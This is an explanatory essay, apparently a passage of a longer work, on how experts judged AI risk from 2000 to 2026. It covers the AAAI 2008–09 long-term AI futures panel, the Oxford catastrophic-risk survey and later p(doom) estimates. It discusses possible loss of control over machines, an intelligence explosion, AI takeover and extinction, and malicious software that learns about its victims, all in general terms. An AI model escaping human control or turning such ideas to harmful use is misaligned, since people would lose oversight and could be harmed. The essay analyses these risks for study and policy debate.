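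Joy's remedy was therefore more likely to work for a technology that few people could use, such as recombinant DNA in 1975, than for the widely available ones he feared.

Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release announcing that Joy had stopped all work on software and hardware. Later that afternoon he conceded that completely unrestrained research was probably naive. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), his reply to Joy published that October, still called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

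None of the speakers doubted that intelligent machines were possible, partly because Hofstadter, as he admitted, had invited no serious naysayers. He wanted to discuss how people should deal with such machines, not whether they could exist. This sensibly kept the debate on its subject, but it made the speakers' agreement very weak evidence of what experts in general thought. One Slashdot reader complained that the organisers should have asked people who had built their careers around making machines intelligent. Several of the speakers arguably had, but few worked in machine learning or neural networks, whose methods later produced most of the progress in AI.

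A conference at Carnegie Mellon had a similar gap. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that nobody there considered whether truly intelligent cyborgs might never be built. One of the speakers was the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985.

### The European roboethics roadmap

Robotics researchers in Europe took a more modest approach. Gianmarco Veruggio, who led a robotics school in Genoa, coordinated a workshop there from 27 February to 3 March 2006 for the European Robotics Research Network (EURON). The workshop resulted in Veruggio's 42-page *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006).

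In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) defined the subject as the ethics that should guide people who design, make and use robots. Under this definition the duties belonged to people, so nobody had to decide whether a robot could have morals of its own. Veruggio thought the work was urgent because outside pressure had already forced nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists to face the consequences of their research.

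The roadmap identified the most evident and urgent ethical problems in each of the main uses of robots. It left deeper treatment to later studies, according to the handbook chapter *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2008). Veruggio explained this caution in *Model behaviour*, when the South Korean government was drafting an ethical charter for robots. He said that a charter should contain answers, but that his field was "still in the phase of identifying the real questions".

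This is a good reason not to write a charter. It is a less convincing reason to put off thinking about machines that people might be unable to control, since a list of questions is easy to write and revise. But the narrow scope had a practical advantage, because engineers and philosophers could discuss robots that people were building. *The Quest for Roboethics* defends similar priorities, arguing that questions about existing relations between people and robots are less ambitious than questions about moral machines, but more important in practice.

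Joy also wanted a code of conduct for engineers, but he differed in that he could imagine it requiring someone to stop their work. He wrote that if he came to believe his own work made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to give it up.

### The Oxford survey

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford University's philosophy faculty, ran a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. During the meeting, participants received an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, and some of them are below.

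| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely single cause of extinction, although respondents thought it less likely than a nuclear war or a pandemic to kill a million people. The median for AI was 5 per cent both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Respondents may have thought that a machine able to kill a billion people could probably kill everyone, or they may have used 5 per cent to mean "unlikely but possible".

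Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they left out blank answers, and some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. Leaving these answers out could have made a large difference to the reported medians. For example, if twelve people gave these percentages for extinction by AI: 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50, the median would be 5. If eight more people left the question blank because they considered the idea absurd, the reported median would still be 5, but counting them as zeros would reduce it to 1.

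They also warned about biases in how people judge risk. People tend to judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen one by one, and they overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Both biases probably affect anyone who has just spent several days hearing about catastrophes.

The report does not give the number of respondents or their occupations. They had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so they probably took such risks more seriously than most academics, and few of them can have been AI researchers. Michie's poll is better evidence of opinion in the field, though it was taken 36 years earlier. The Oxford questionnaire had the advantage that people answered in percentages instead of words such as "negligible" and "substantial".

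Respondents also made suggestions for policymakers, but those on AI and other emerging technologies conflicted. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have them first and understand the risks.

### Kurzweil and the mood before the AAAI panel

By then far more people had read Kurzweil than any survey of experts. His book *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, was a bestseller. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), which announced a free public event that May, quoted him using "singularity" in the looser sense of very rapid change, which he expected to transform human life irreversibly. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) listed about 1,800 seats. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Kurzweil founded what became an annual event with the investor Peter Thiel and MIRI,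 a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Academic AI had a small presence. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and later joined the AAAI panel, spoke at the first summit. But *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's account, says that he mostly described his laboratory's self-driving car and said little about the singularity. Hofstadter, who also spoke, has described Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas, which are very hard to separate because both men are smart.

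On 15 July 2006, Kurzweil also gave an invited talk to the fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society had elected for their contributions to AI. Chao and Aggarwal (2006) recorded in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* his argument that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, meaning that judges could not tell its typed conversation from a person's.

At least one academic AI researcher was undecided. BJK (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, imagined leaving a human-level machine to improve itself and coming back on Monday to find it gone. He thought people in 2050 might laugh at this, as people had laughed at the physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, but added, "But perhaps not."

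Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, probably expressed the more common attitude. He told Forbes (2009) a few months after the panel met that human-comparable AI was "really hard" and nowhere close, and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. That is one student's impression, but Selman, the panel's co-chair, remembered something similar. He later wrote that the warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped.

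Some panellists thought they were meeting amid a "perception of urgency by non-experts", according to AAAI's interim report, which cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film with the same title as examples. The chairs treated Kurzweil as the leading representative of the utopian view and traced fears about losing control of robots to popular novels and films. These were the views most of the public had encountered.

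## How did the AAAI panel of 2008–09 work, and what did it report?

The AAAI panel had 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers, who worked in three subgroups for several months and then met at Asilomar in February 2009. Overall, they doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of machines on a large scale, but they wanted more research on how complex systems behave. The two chairs published a short interim report that August. It contains no probabilities, no vote and very little argument, and the planned full report apparently never came out.

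### Horvitz's reasons

Eric Horvitz was AAAI's president and a researcher at Microsoft when he commissioned the panel in 2008. He had trained in both medicine and computer science, and his doctoral thesis was about how a machine should act when it lacks the time or computing power to work out the best action.

In the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that computer scientists would have to make some sort of statement "sooner or later", because technologists and people worried about intelligent machines were speaking out more. He thought technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that resembled the Rapture, some Christians' belief that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven.

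The panel therefore began largely as a reply to outsiders. By contrast, Paul Berg had organised his first meeting on biological hazards after colleagues objected to an experiment planned in his own laboratory, and Robert Trappl had become troubled by the possible effects of his own research. Horvitz's starting point probably affected what the panel's members spent their time on, though it doesn't make their answers wrong. According to AAAI's interim report, the subgroup on loss of control examined the concerns of lay people, "as popularized in science fiction".

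### The terms of reference

AAAI's page on the panel gives the terms of reference in full. Besides the questions about timing, loss of control and guidelines, they asked members to consider:

- the prospect that computers would reach human-level ability in various respects, or surpass it
- whether successes in several areas at once could disrupt society
- what socioeconomic, legal and ethical problems might follow
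- how people's relationships with computers, and their opinions of them, might change
- what analysis, practices or "machinery" people could prepare in advance

This page is a better source than the one on Horvitz's website, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. At least one copy of the page on his website breaks off mid-word and then credits AI with developing coronavirus vaccines, so that text cannot date from 2008.

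The panel had a very broad brief that covered the timing of human-level AI, jobs, the law, ethics and the control of machines. Either of the first two subjects could have taken up its whole year. When Horvitz later proposed a study lasting a hundred years, he concluded that many of the subjects "would not be easy to address in a single setting".

### The members

The table groups the 25 members by the main field each was known for, though many worked in several.

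| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Thomas Dietterich, David McAllester, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Waltz |
| Robotics | Alan Mackworth, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso |
| Reasoning, planning and decisions | Craig Boutilier, Tom Dean, Eric Horvitz (co-chair), Sheila McIlraith, Bart Selman (co-chair) |
| Several agents that cooperate, negotiate or trade | Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Milind Tambe, Michael Wellman |
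| Language and the web | Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz |
| Medicine | Greg Cooper |
| Legal reasoning | Edwina Rissland |
| Cognitive science and philosophy | Margaret Boden |

The panel's members were eminent. Selman, for example, was already a fellow of the society, and AI Magazine's *Congratulations to the 2000 AAAI Fellows!* credited him with widely used randomised methods for reasoning, search and planning. Seven of the 25 members were women, whereas the 1972 panel at Villa Serbelloni consisted of ten men, none of whom took part this time. Boden was the main link with the earlier meetings, since she had written about AI's social effects for Trappl in 1983.

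Horvitz's hundred-year study, AI100, later described the panel as more varied than this. In the preface to its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), its standing committee wrote that Horvitz had brought together AI experts "along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, and law". Boden fits the first two descriptions. Rissland could fit the third, though she was a computer scientist who built programs that reason about legal cases. AAAI's interim report describes the members only as computer scientists and leading AI researchers.

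In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen remarked that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at Asilomar. They belonged to that community and had just published a book on designing machines that make moral decisions, so they were not neutral, but their remark was correct. William Olson had complained in 1972 that Donald Michie's panel needed political scientists and philosophers, and 37 years later the AAAI panel had at most one philosopher.

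### Months of discussion and a weekend

McAllester chaired the subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", Tambe chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", and Waltz chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges". The subgroups did much of their work remotely before meeting at Asilomar. Horvitz described that meeting as the "final gathering" of a one-year study, and AI100's committee wrote that the members went there to share and discuss what the subgroups had found. At Villa Serbelloni, by contrast, people had produced their outline and their joint conclusion in the same five days.

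A photograph on AAAI's page shows 19 named people at the meeting. Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone are not among them, so about a quarter of the panel may have taken part only by email and phone.

The sources disagree about the meeting's dates. AAAI's page and Horvitz's page both give 21–22 February 2009, a Saturday and Sunday. The New York Times gave 25 February, a Wednesday, and AI100's committee remembered a three-day meeting. The interim report gives only the end of February. The weekend is most likely, because the organisers put those dates in the caption to their own photograph. The third day could be the Friday when people arrived, though nobody has said so.

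The meeting was private. Members first presented it to other scientists on 15 July, at the international AI conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists the session for 2 to 3 pm. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and the six speakers were Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. Tambe and Waltz could speak for the subgroups they had led, but McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on loss of control, was not on the programme.

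### What the interim report contains

Horvitz and Selman's interim report is less than 2,000 words long. Its paragraphs often combine a judgement, a recommendation and a topic of discussion, which are easy to confuse, so the table separates them.

| Subgroup | Judgements | Recommendations | Discussed without a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control | An intelligence explosion, a singularity and large-scale loss of control are unlikely | Study how to verify complex systems; define "intelligence explosion" (some members only); explain to the public why experts are comfortable | Rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems |
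| Shorter-term challenges | No known case yet of criminals using AI in the ways the subgroup feared | Study privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and defences against criminal use | How malware might learn about its victims |
| Ethical and legal issues | None | More research, with help from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars | Liability, high-stakes decisions, machines that simulate feeling |

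All three subgroups' names had changed by the time the chairs wrote the interim report. Waltz's changed only from "challenges" to "issues", but McAllester's lost the word "Guidelines", and Tambe's subgroup on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances became one on "shorter-term challenges". The report also contains no guidelines for research and no dates, although AAAI had asked the panel for a view on when AI might succeed and to consider the value of guidelines. The members may have discussed both at length, but the report does not give their views.

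### Intelligence explosion and loss of control

McAllester's subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the idea of an intelligence explosion. The chairs wrote in AAAI's interim report that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

The panel's judgement about loss of control applied only to "large-scale" cases. It did not claim that machines would always do what people wanted, and its judgement is compatible with smaller failures like Norbert Wiener's example of a factory owner who goes bankrupt because he cannot stop his machines in time. The chairs reported a "shared sense" that more research was needed on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to avoid surprises.

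Verifying a system means proving that it will stay within certain limits, which testing can't do. Suppose a program controls a pump that gives a patient painkillers, and it sets the dose from 100 sensors that each read either on or off. The sensors have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. But if the program's last step replaces any dose above 10 milligrams an hour with 10, an engineer can prove, without testing any combinations, that the program never sets a dose above 10.

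The proof does not show that 10 milligrams is a safe limit for a child, or that this patient needs a painkiller at all. Somebody still has to choose the right limit, which is much harder for a robot that moves around a city than for a pump. Wiener raised the same worry in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine.

Members also looked at researchers' attempts to turn Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics into formal rules a program could follow. In Asimov's science fiction, robots must not injure people, must obey them unless that would injure someone, and must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Horvitz later suggested formalizing such laws by combining automatic theorem proving, program verification and decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. A program built this way might reject any plan whose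 chance of injuring someone was above a fixed limit, but it would need a definition of injury and a reliable way to estimate that chance.

Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of it. This was a good idea because a machine that could improve itself by rewriting only its software might do so in hours, whereas one that needed new chips would have to wait months for a factory to make them, which would give people more time to notice and intervene. The chairs expected technical work of this kind to clarify the likelihood and risks of such events.

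This makes the panel's scepticism slightly awkward, because it is hard to say how likely something is before deciding what it means. The members could reasonably have answered that every version they had come across seemed unlikely. But then the subgroup was premature in suggesting that people and organisations outside the field be told about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and have their attention directed to shorter-term problems. It would have made more sense to do the research first.

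The New York Times reported that people at the meeting generally discounted the ideas of a highly centralised superintelligence and of intelligence arising spontaneously from the internet. Even if they were right about the internet, that is no reason to reject I. J. Good's argument, because he imagined people deliberately building the first ultraintelligent machine.

### Nearer problems

Tambe's subgroup dealt with what the chairs called "rough edges", places where AI research touches society and might cause trouble. The first was privacy. AAAI's interim report recommends "redoubling" research on using AI to protect privacy while letting companies adapt their services to each customer. For example, a phone could learn its owner's tastes and choose from a list of restaurants by itself, so no company would receive a record of where she had eaten.

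Tom Mitchell told the New York Times that the weekend had changed his mind about this subject. He had arrived very optimistic about AI and thinking that Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out more, especially about the "vast amounts of data" that people were collecting about personal lives, though he did not say he had come to agree with Joy or Kurzweil.

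The subgroup also wanted machines to work better with people, partly by explaining their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they were. In 1983, Boden had complained that expert systems could do little more than list the rules they had applied. Stating uncertainty would be an improvement, because a doctor would treat a recommendation differently if she saw that the program rated it 55 per cent likely to be right instead of 95.

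Another aim was "fluid transitions" between automated reasoning and human control. Horvitz later gave China Airlines flight 006 as an example of what can go wrong. In 1985 one of the aircraft's four engines lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust. The captain switched it off without first making the necessary correction himself, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The autopilot had kept the problem manageable but made it less obvious, so the captain took over at a bad moment. A better system might have warned him how much it was correcting and what he would have to do next.

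Crime was the most speculative of the subgroup's topics. The chairs imagined viruses and other malicious software that could learn about a person or organisation for a long time and then secretly do something harmful. It might read a company's email for months, find out who approves payments and when she goes on holiday, and send a convincing invoice to her deputy while she is away. Horvitz later called this "criminal AI" and included attacks by governments. The New York Times reported that people at the meeting also asked what a criminal could do with a synthetic voice that passed for a human one. It added that some computer worms were so hard to exterminate that they could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

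The chairs wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used AI in this way, but they still recommended work on security, cryptography, modelling users and detecting intruders "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". There was no evidence of an intelligence explosion either, yet on that subject the subgroup mainly advised the public to worry less. The difference is defensible, because criminals already wrote malicious software and needed only better tools. Still, it means that lack of evidence cannot have been the panel's only reason for scepticism about loss of control.

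### Ethical and legal issues

Waltz's subgroup discussed systems that might one day make important decisions or advise the people who make them. AAAI's interim report gives two examples, choosing a medical treatment and targeting a weapon. The members considered whether existing law was adequate for such systems, particularly on liability when a system behaves in a harmful way that nobody foresaw.

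The chairs named the problem of liability but did not suggest a rule for resolving it. Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends treatments and keeps learning from the hospital's patients. A year later it recommends the wrong drug and a patient dies. The manufacturer can say the program worked properly when it was sold, the hospital that it followed the instructions, and the doctor that the program had been right more often than she was. Each has a reasonable defence, but a court must still decide who pays.

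The subgroup was also interested in machines that act as if they have feelings. The chairs asked what follows when a system appears to care about someone although "such feelings do not exist in reality". Horvitz had built such a system, which asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen told her it was sorry to hear that. The New York Times reports that a doctor later told Horvitz this was a great idea, because he had no time for sympathy himself. This makes the problem harder, since the alternative to simulated sympathy for that doctor's patients may be no sympathy at all.

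This subgroup had the least to recommend. It mainly discussed the value of investing more in research and involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. That was sensible advice, but AAAI could have included more of these experts on the panel itself.

### Jobs and weapons

AAAI's terms of reference mentioned socioeconomic issues. According to the New York Times, people at the meeting thought it was a legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and they discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and service robots. The interim report doesn't mention unemployment. It lists the fields where members expected AI to do good, including healthcare, transport, education and commerce, but doesn't discuss what would happen to the people who worked in them. Boden and Nils Nilsson had covered unemployment more fully in 1983.

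The newspaper also reported that the members agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. In the interim report, weapons appear only as an example of a high-stakes decision. Horvitz mentioned to the reporter that some research could be done in a high-security laboratory, but he and Selman left this out of the interim report too.

The members clearly discussed more than the interim report covers, and what the chairs left out was generally more alarming than what they included. The chairs may have been saving these subjects for the final report, or may have left out points on which members disagreed. The newspaper's account is not necessarily fairer, since a journalist has reasons to emphasise killer robots.

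### The reasons for the scepticism

The chairs gave no figures for any of the outcomes they considered unlikely. Participants in the Oxford survey of July 2008 did answer in percentages, and their median estimate for human extinction through superintelligent AI before 2100 was 5 per cent. Someone could honestly describe either that or a one-in-a-million chance as a low likelihood. In a world of 7 billion people, however, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 350 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 7,000. A government would want to know which the panel meant when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

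The chairs did not report a vote. They used phrases such as "overall", "shared sense" and "some panelists", which suggest a majority, near agreement and a minority respectively, but do not show how many members disagreed. McAllester seems to have been one who did. He later wrote in an email that many people had supported the wording on low likelihood, but that he thought an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades should not be dismissed.

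Barbara Grosz's 2015 slides about Horvitz's hundred-year study include, among the panel's findings, differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control and about utopian or dystopian futures. The interim report gives little sign of these differences. The slides also mention technical surprises that might produce a jump in capabilities, and give deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as an example. The example probably reflects hindsight, since Selman wrote that AI researchers had not predicted deep learning's success and that many had moved away from neural networks, though the general point about surprises may well date from 2009.

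The most serious omission is that the chairs never set out "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists," which the subgroup wanted experts to share with the public. They came closest when they mentioned, in explaining how their meeting differed from the biologists' 1975 meeting, that AI researchers found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to think human-level machines were a long way off, but it has no bearing on what would happen after somebody built one, which was what Good had written about.

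Selman later summarised the general sentiment as a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". This is easier to defend than the claim that the danger is unlikely, because a person can think a danger serious and still believe there is time to study it. John McCarthy had taken a similar position in 1972, when he said that policy on human-level AI could wait until people understood more. But anyone who takes this position needs a way to tell when to stop waiting, and the interim report does not offer one.

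### The final report

In July 2009 the New York Times said a report was due later that year. The interim report came out in August, and its opening paragraph says that the final one "has not yet been issued". The 2012 AAAI chapter reprinted the interim report, and the chapter's abstract repeats that sentence word for word.

The panel does not appear to have published a final report. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still contained only the chairs' text, the slides from Pasadena and the newspaper article. It labelled the chairs' text "Report from the Panel Chairs", without the word "interim", so a visitor could easily mistake it for the final report. AI100's committee, which included Horvitz, Grosz, Mackworth and Mitchell, mentioned only "a short written report" when it described the panel in 2016.

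None of them explained what had happened to the longer version. The other 23 members never published a text with their names on it, so anyone who quotes the panel's conclusions is quoting a summary by its two chairs.

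## Why did experts differ over how worried to be?

Two experts can agree about what AI might do but differ over how worried to be, because one thinks the danger is further off or harder to prepare for. Expert opinion has moved towards concern since the AAAI panel met. In one survey of AI researchers published in September 2026, about half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more, though more of them worried about false information.

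### Four positions

Many experts have thought the danger unlikely. This was the AAAI panel's prevailing view, and in 1972 about half of those who answered Michie's question about takeover called the risk negligible. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is among those most confident today that the danger is unlikely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links him to a scenario in which people don't build unfriendly AI and the risk is below 0.01 per cent.

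Other doubters criticize the case for danger without estimating its probability. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon and also trained in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Khlaaf's standard is fair, but it applies equally to claims that the likelihood is low. Xing's point is a reason to think one route to disaster is less likely, but it doesn't address slower routes that don't involve a virus. For example, David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10%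 chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy.

Some experts thought the danger possible but too distant to act on. In 1972, John McCarthy wanted policy to wait, although he believed machines could probably surpass people in every way. Bart Selman later described a similar mood on the AAAI panel, one of no great urgency.

A third group considers the danger serious enough to study now. Norbert Wiener belonged to it in 1960, and David McAllester probably did in 2009. Its best-known members today are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and that "nobody knows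 how to estimate it". He treats this ignorance as a reason for caution, while an expert who thinks the danger unlikely may see it as a reason to work on something better understood.

The remaining position is that present harms deserve attention first. The European roboticists who met in Genoa in 2006 leaned toward this view, as did part of the AAAI panel. In AAAI's interim report, the chairs noted that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes "while overlooking the broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges" in ordinary uses of AI. This argument depends on attention being scarce, as it is for a minister with limited time who has to choose between unemployment and superintelligence. Researchers have to choose less often, because a method of proving that a medical pump never exceeds a safe dose might later help them check a more capable machine.

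Bill Joy's proposal to give up some lines of research goes beyond all four positions, as does the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

### Holding more than one position

The AAAI panel's interim report contains at least three of these positions, since its chairs were sceptical, asked for research, and advised concentrating on shorter-term problems. These positions are compatible if the research costs little, but readers with opposite views could each find a sentence to quote.

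The same person can also see little risk in current AI and a serious risk in future systems. Evan Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he also said that the risk from the models then available was low. Somebody who asked him only about current products would have taken him for a sceptic, because his worry was about future systems.

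*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the AI company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI) have mentioned chances of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews, while their companies kept developing AI. This may be hypocrisy, or they may believe that rivals would carry on anyway, so one company stopping would remove little of the risk.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what experts have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Their scepticism may have come before the lack of reading, since people who find an idea silly don't usually read much about it. If so, reading more might not make them more worried.

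### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Even an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for. Let L be the loss from the disaster, p the chance that it happens if nobody prepares, and r the share of that risk that preparation would remove. Preparing then lowers the expected loss by p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when that amount is greater than its cost, C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would destroy $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and that preparing for it would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. The expected saving from preparing is $10 trillion multiplied by the probability of the disaster, which exceeds the cost when that probability is above 0.5 per cent.

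With these numbers, a person who thinks the disaster has a 1 in 100 chance should still want to pay, even though she could honestly call it unlikely. Someone who agrees with LeCun should not want to pay. The AAAI panel's "low likelihood" could mean a chance high enough to justify paying or one too low to justify it.

The threshold depends just as much on r, which people argue about far less. If the same $50 billion removed only a thousandth of the risk, preparing would be worth the money only if p were above 50 per cent. In 1972 nobody knew what kind of research would make a superhuman machine controllable, so r may have been tiny, which would have been a better reason for McCarthy to wait than the ones he gave.

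The formula also leaves out several things that matter:

- It counts C as a bill for research. If preparing also means delaying AI, the cost includes the medicines and income that people would have had sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* approaches the problem from this side and asks how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.
- It does not distinguish the people who pay from the people who lose. A company may collect most of the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the danger.
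- The same $50 billion might prevent more harm elsewhere, which is what people who put present harms first believe.
- Nobody knows how to put a price on human extinction. If L is allowed to grow without limit, even a one-in-a-trillion chance justifies any expense, and most people would rather distrust the formula than accept that.

### The argument for waiting

The formula also leaves out the option of preparing later. McCarthy argued that people could wait, because later they would know more and could make better policy. This is often true, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, people who waited will have avoided all the work of preparing for it.

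But the saving depends on getting a warning in time. Suppose people eventually learn for certain whether the disaster is coming, and let q be the chance that they learn early enough for precautions to work as well as they would now. If people prepare now, they gain p × r × L − C. If they wait, they take precautions only if the danger is real and the warning comes in time, so they gain q × p × (r × L − C). The table uses the same invented values for L, r and C.

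| Chance of disaster (p) | Gain from preparing now | Gain from waiting, if the warning is sure to be in time | Chance of a timely warning needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.05 | Any chance at all |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | About 50% |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.20 | About 75% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.00 | About 95% |

Waiting makes sense for people who think the disaster is barely likely enough to worry about. For people who share Hinton's guess of 10 per cent, it makes sense only if they are almost sure that a warning will come in time. Two experts who agree about how much warning to expect could therefore still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how likely the disaster is.

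Recent forecasts do not suggest that experts can predict AI progress far ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which nearly reached that figure. The model presumably existed when the survey opened, so the experts were underestimating both what AI could already do and what it would do by December.

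This was one measure in one year, and completing longer software tasks is not in itself a disaster. But the result makes it harder to assume that researchers will notice the important change years beforehand. Bengio has said that climate change gave people decades to respond and that AI may not.

The other condition is that precautions still work when people add them late. Some do, such as a spending limit, which a bank can put on a finished program in an afternoon. Michie's city is a harder case, because by the time its inhabitants notice that nobody understands the computers, they depend on them for water and electricity. Verification methods may take decades to develop, so a five-year warning would be too short.

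The biologists of the 1970s instead took precautions first and loosened them as the evidence came in. This does more harm than waiting for evidence if the danger is imaginary, but much less if the danger is real and arrives early.

Waiting produces knowledge only if someone does research in the meantime, and the AAAI panel's chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely an intelligence explosion was. So even someone who accepts McCarthy's argument about policy has a reason to start studying the problem at once.

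### The argument from experts' comfort

The AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public partly by telling people that scientists were comfortable. Many outsiders were already judging the risk by how worried experts seemed. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), the writer asked why Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn people, and why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky were not worried enough to show support. These people presumably knew more than the writer did, yet seemed much less concerned.

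People who build AI systems know how often they fail, so they have good reason to doubt that these systems will take over the world next year. But that knowledge is mostly about present systems. To judge what will happen in fifty years, they would have to predict what other people will invent and how companies and governments will use it, and building AI systems gives them little practice in either.

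Experts' record on long-run predictions is poor. Breezy Scroll, a news site, quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who said that expert polls "don't have a good track record", and cites 2012 research that found AI experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than other people's. In the 2026 forecasts, the public's median for the length of task a model would manage by the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. The two groups differed much more over when a model would manage eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2028.

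If AI researchers' poor forecasting record is a reason to doubt the AAAI panel's reassurances, it is equally a reason to doubt Hinton's 10 per cent estimate.

Experts also have a stake in how worried people are. In 2009 a frightened public might have asked governments to restrict AI research or stop funding it, so AI researchers had something to gain from keeping the public calm. Staff at AI companies have a stake too, but it is less clear whether they gain more from alarm or reassurance, because a warning that a product may become powerful enough to destroy the world can also advertise it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews about these risks with twelve current and former employees of the largest AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the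 company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk.

An expert with a personal stake can still be right, and nobody can calculate how much to adjust for that stake. The best remedy is for experts to give their reasons, which others can check without trusting the expert.

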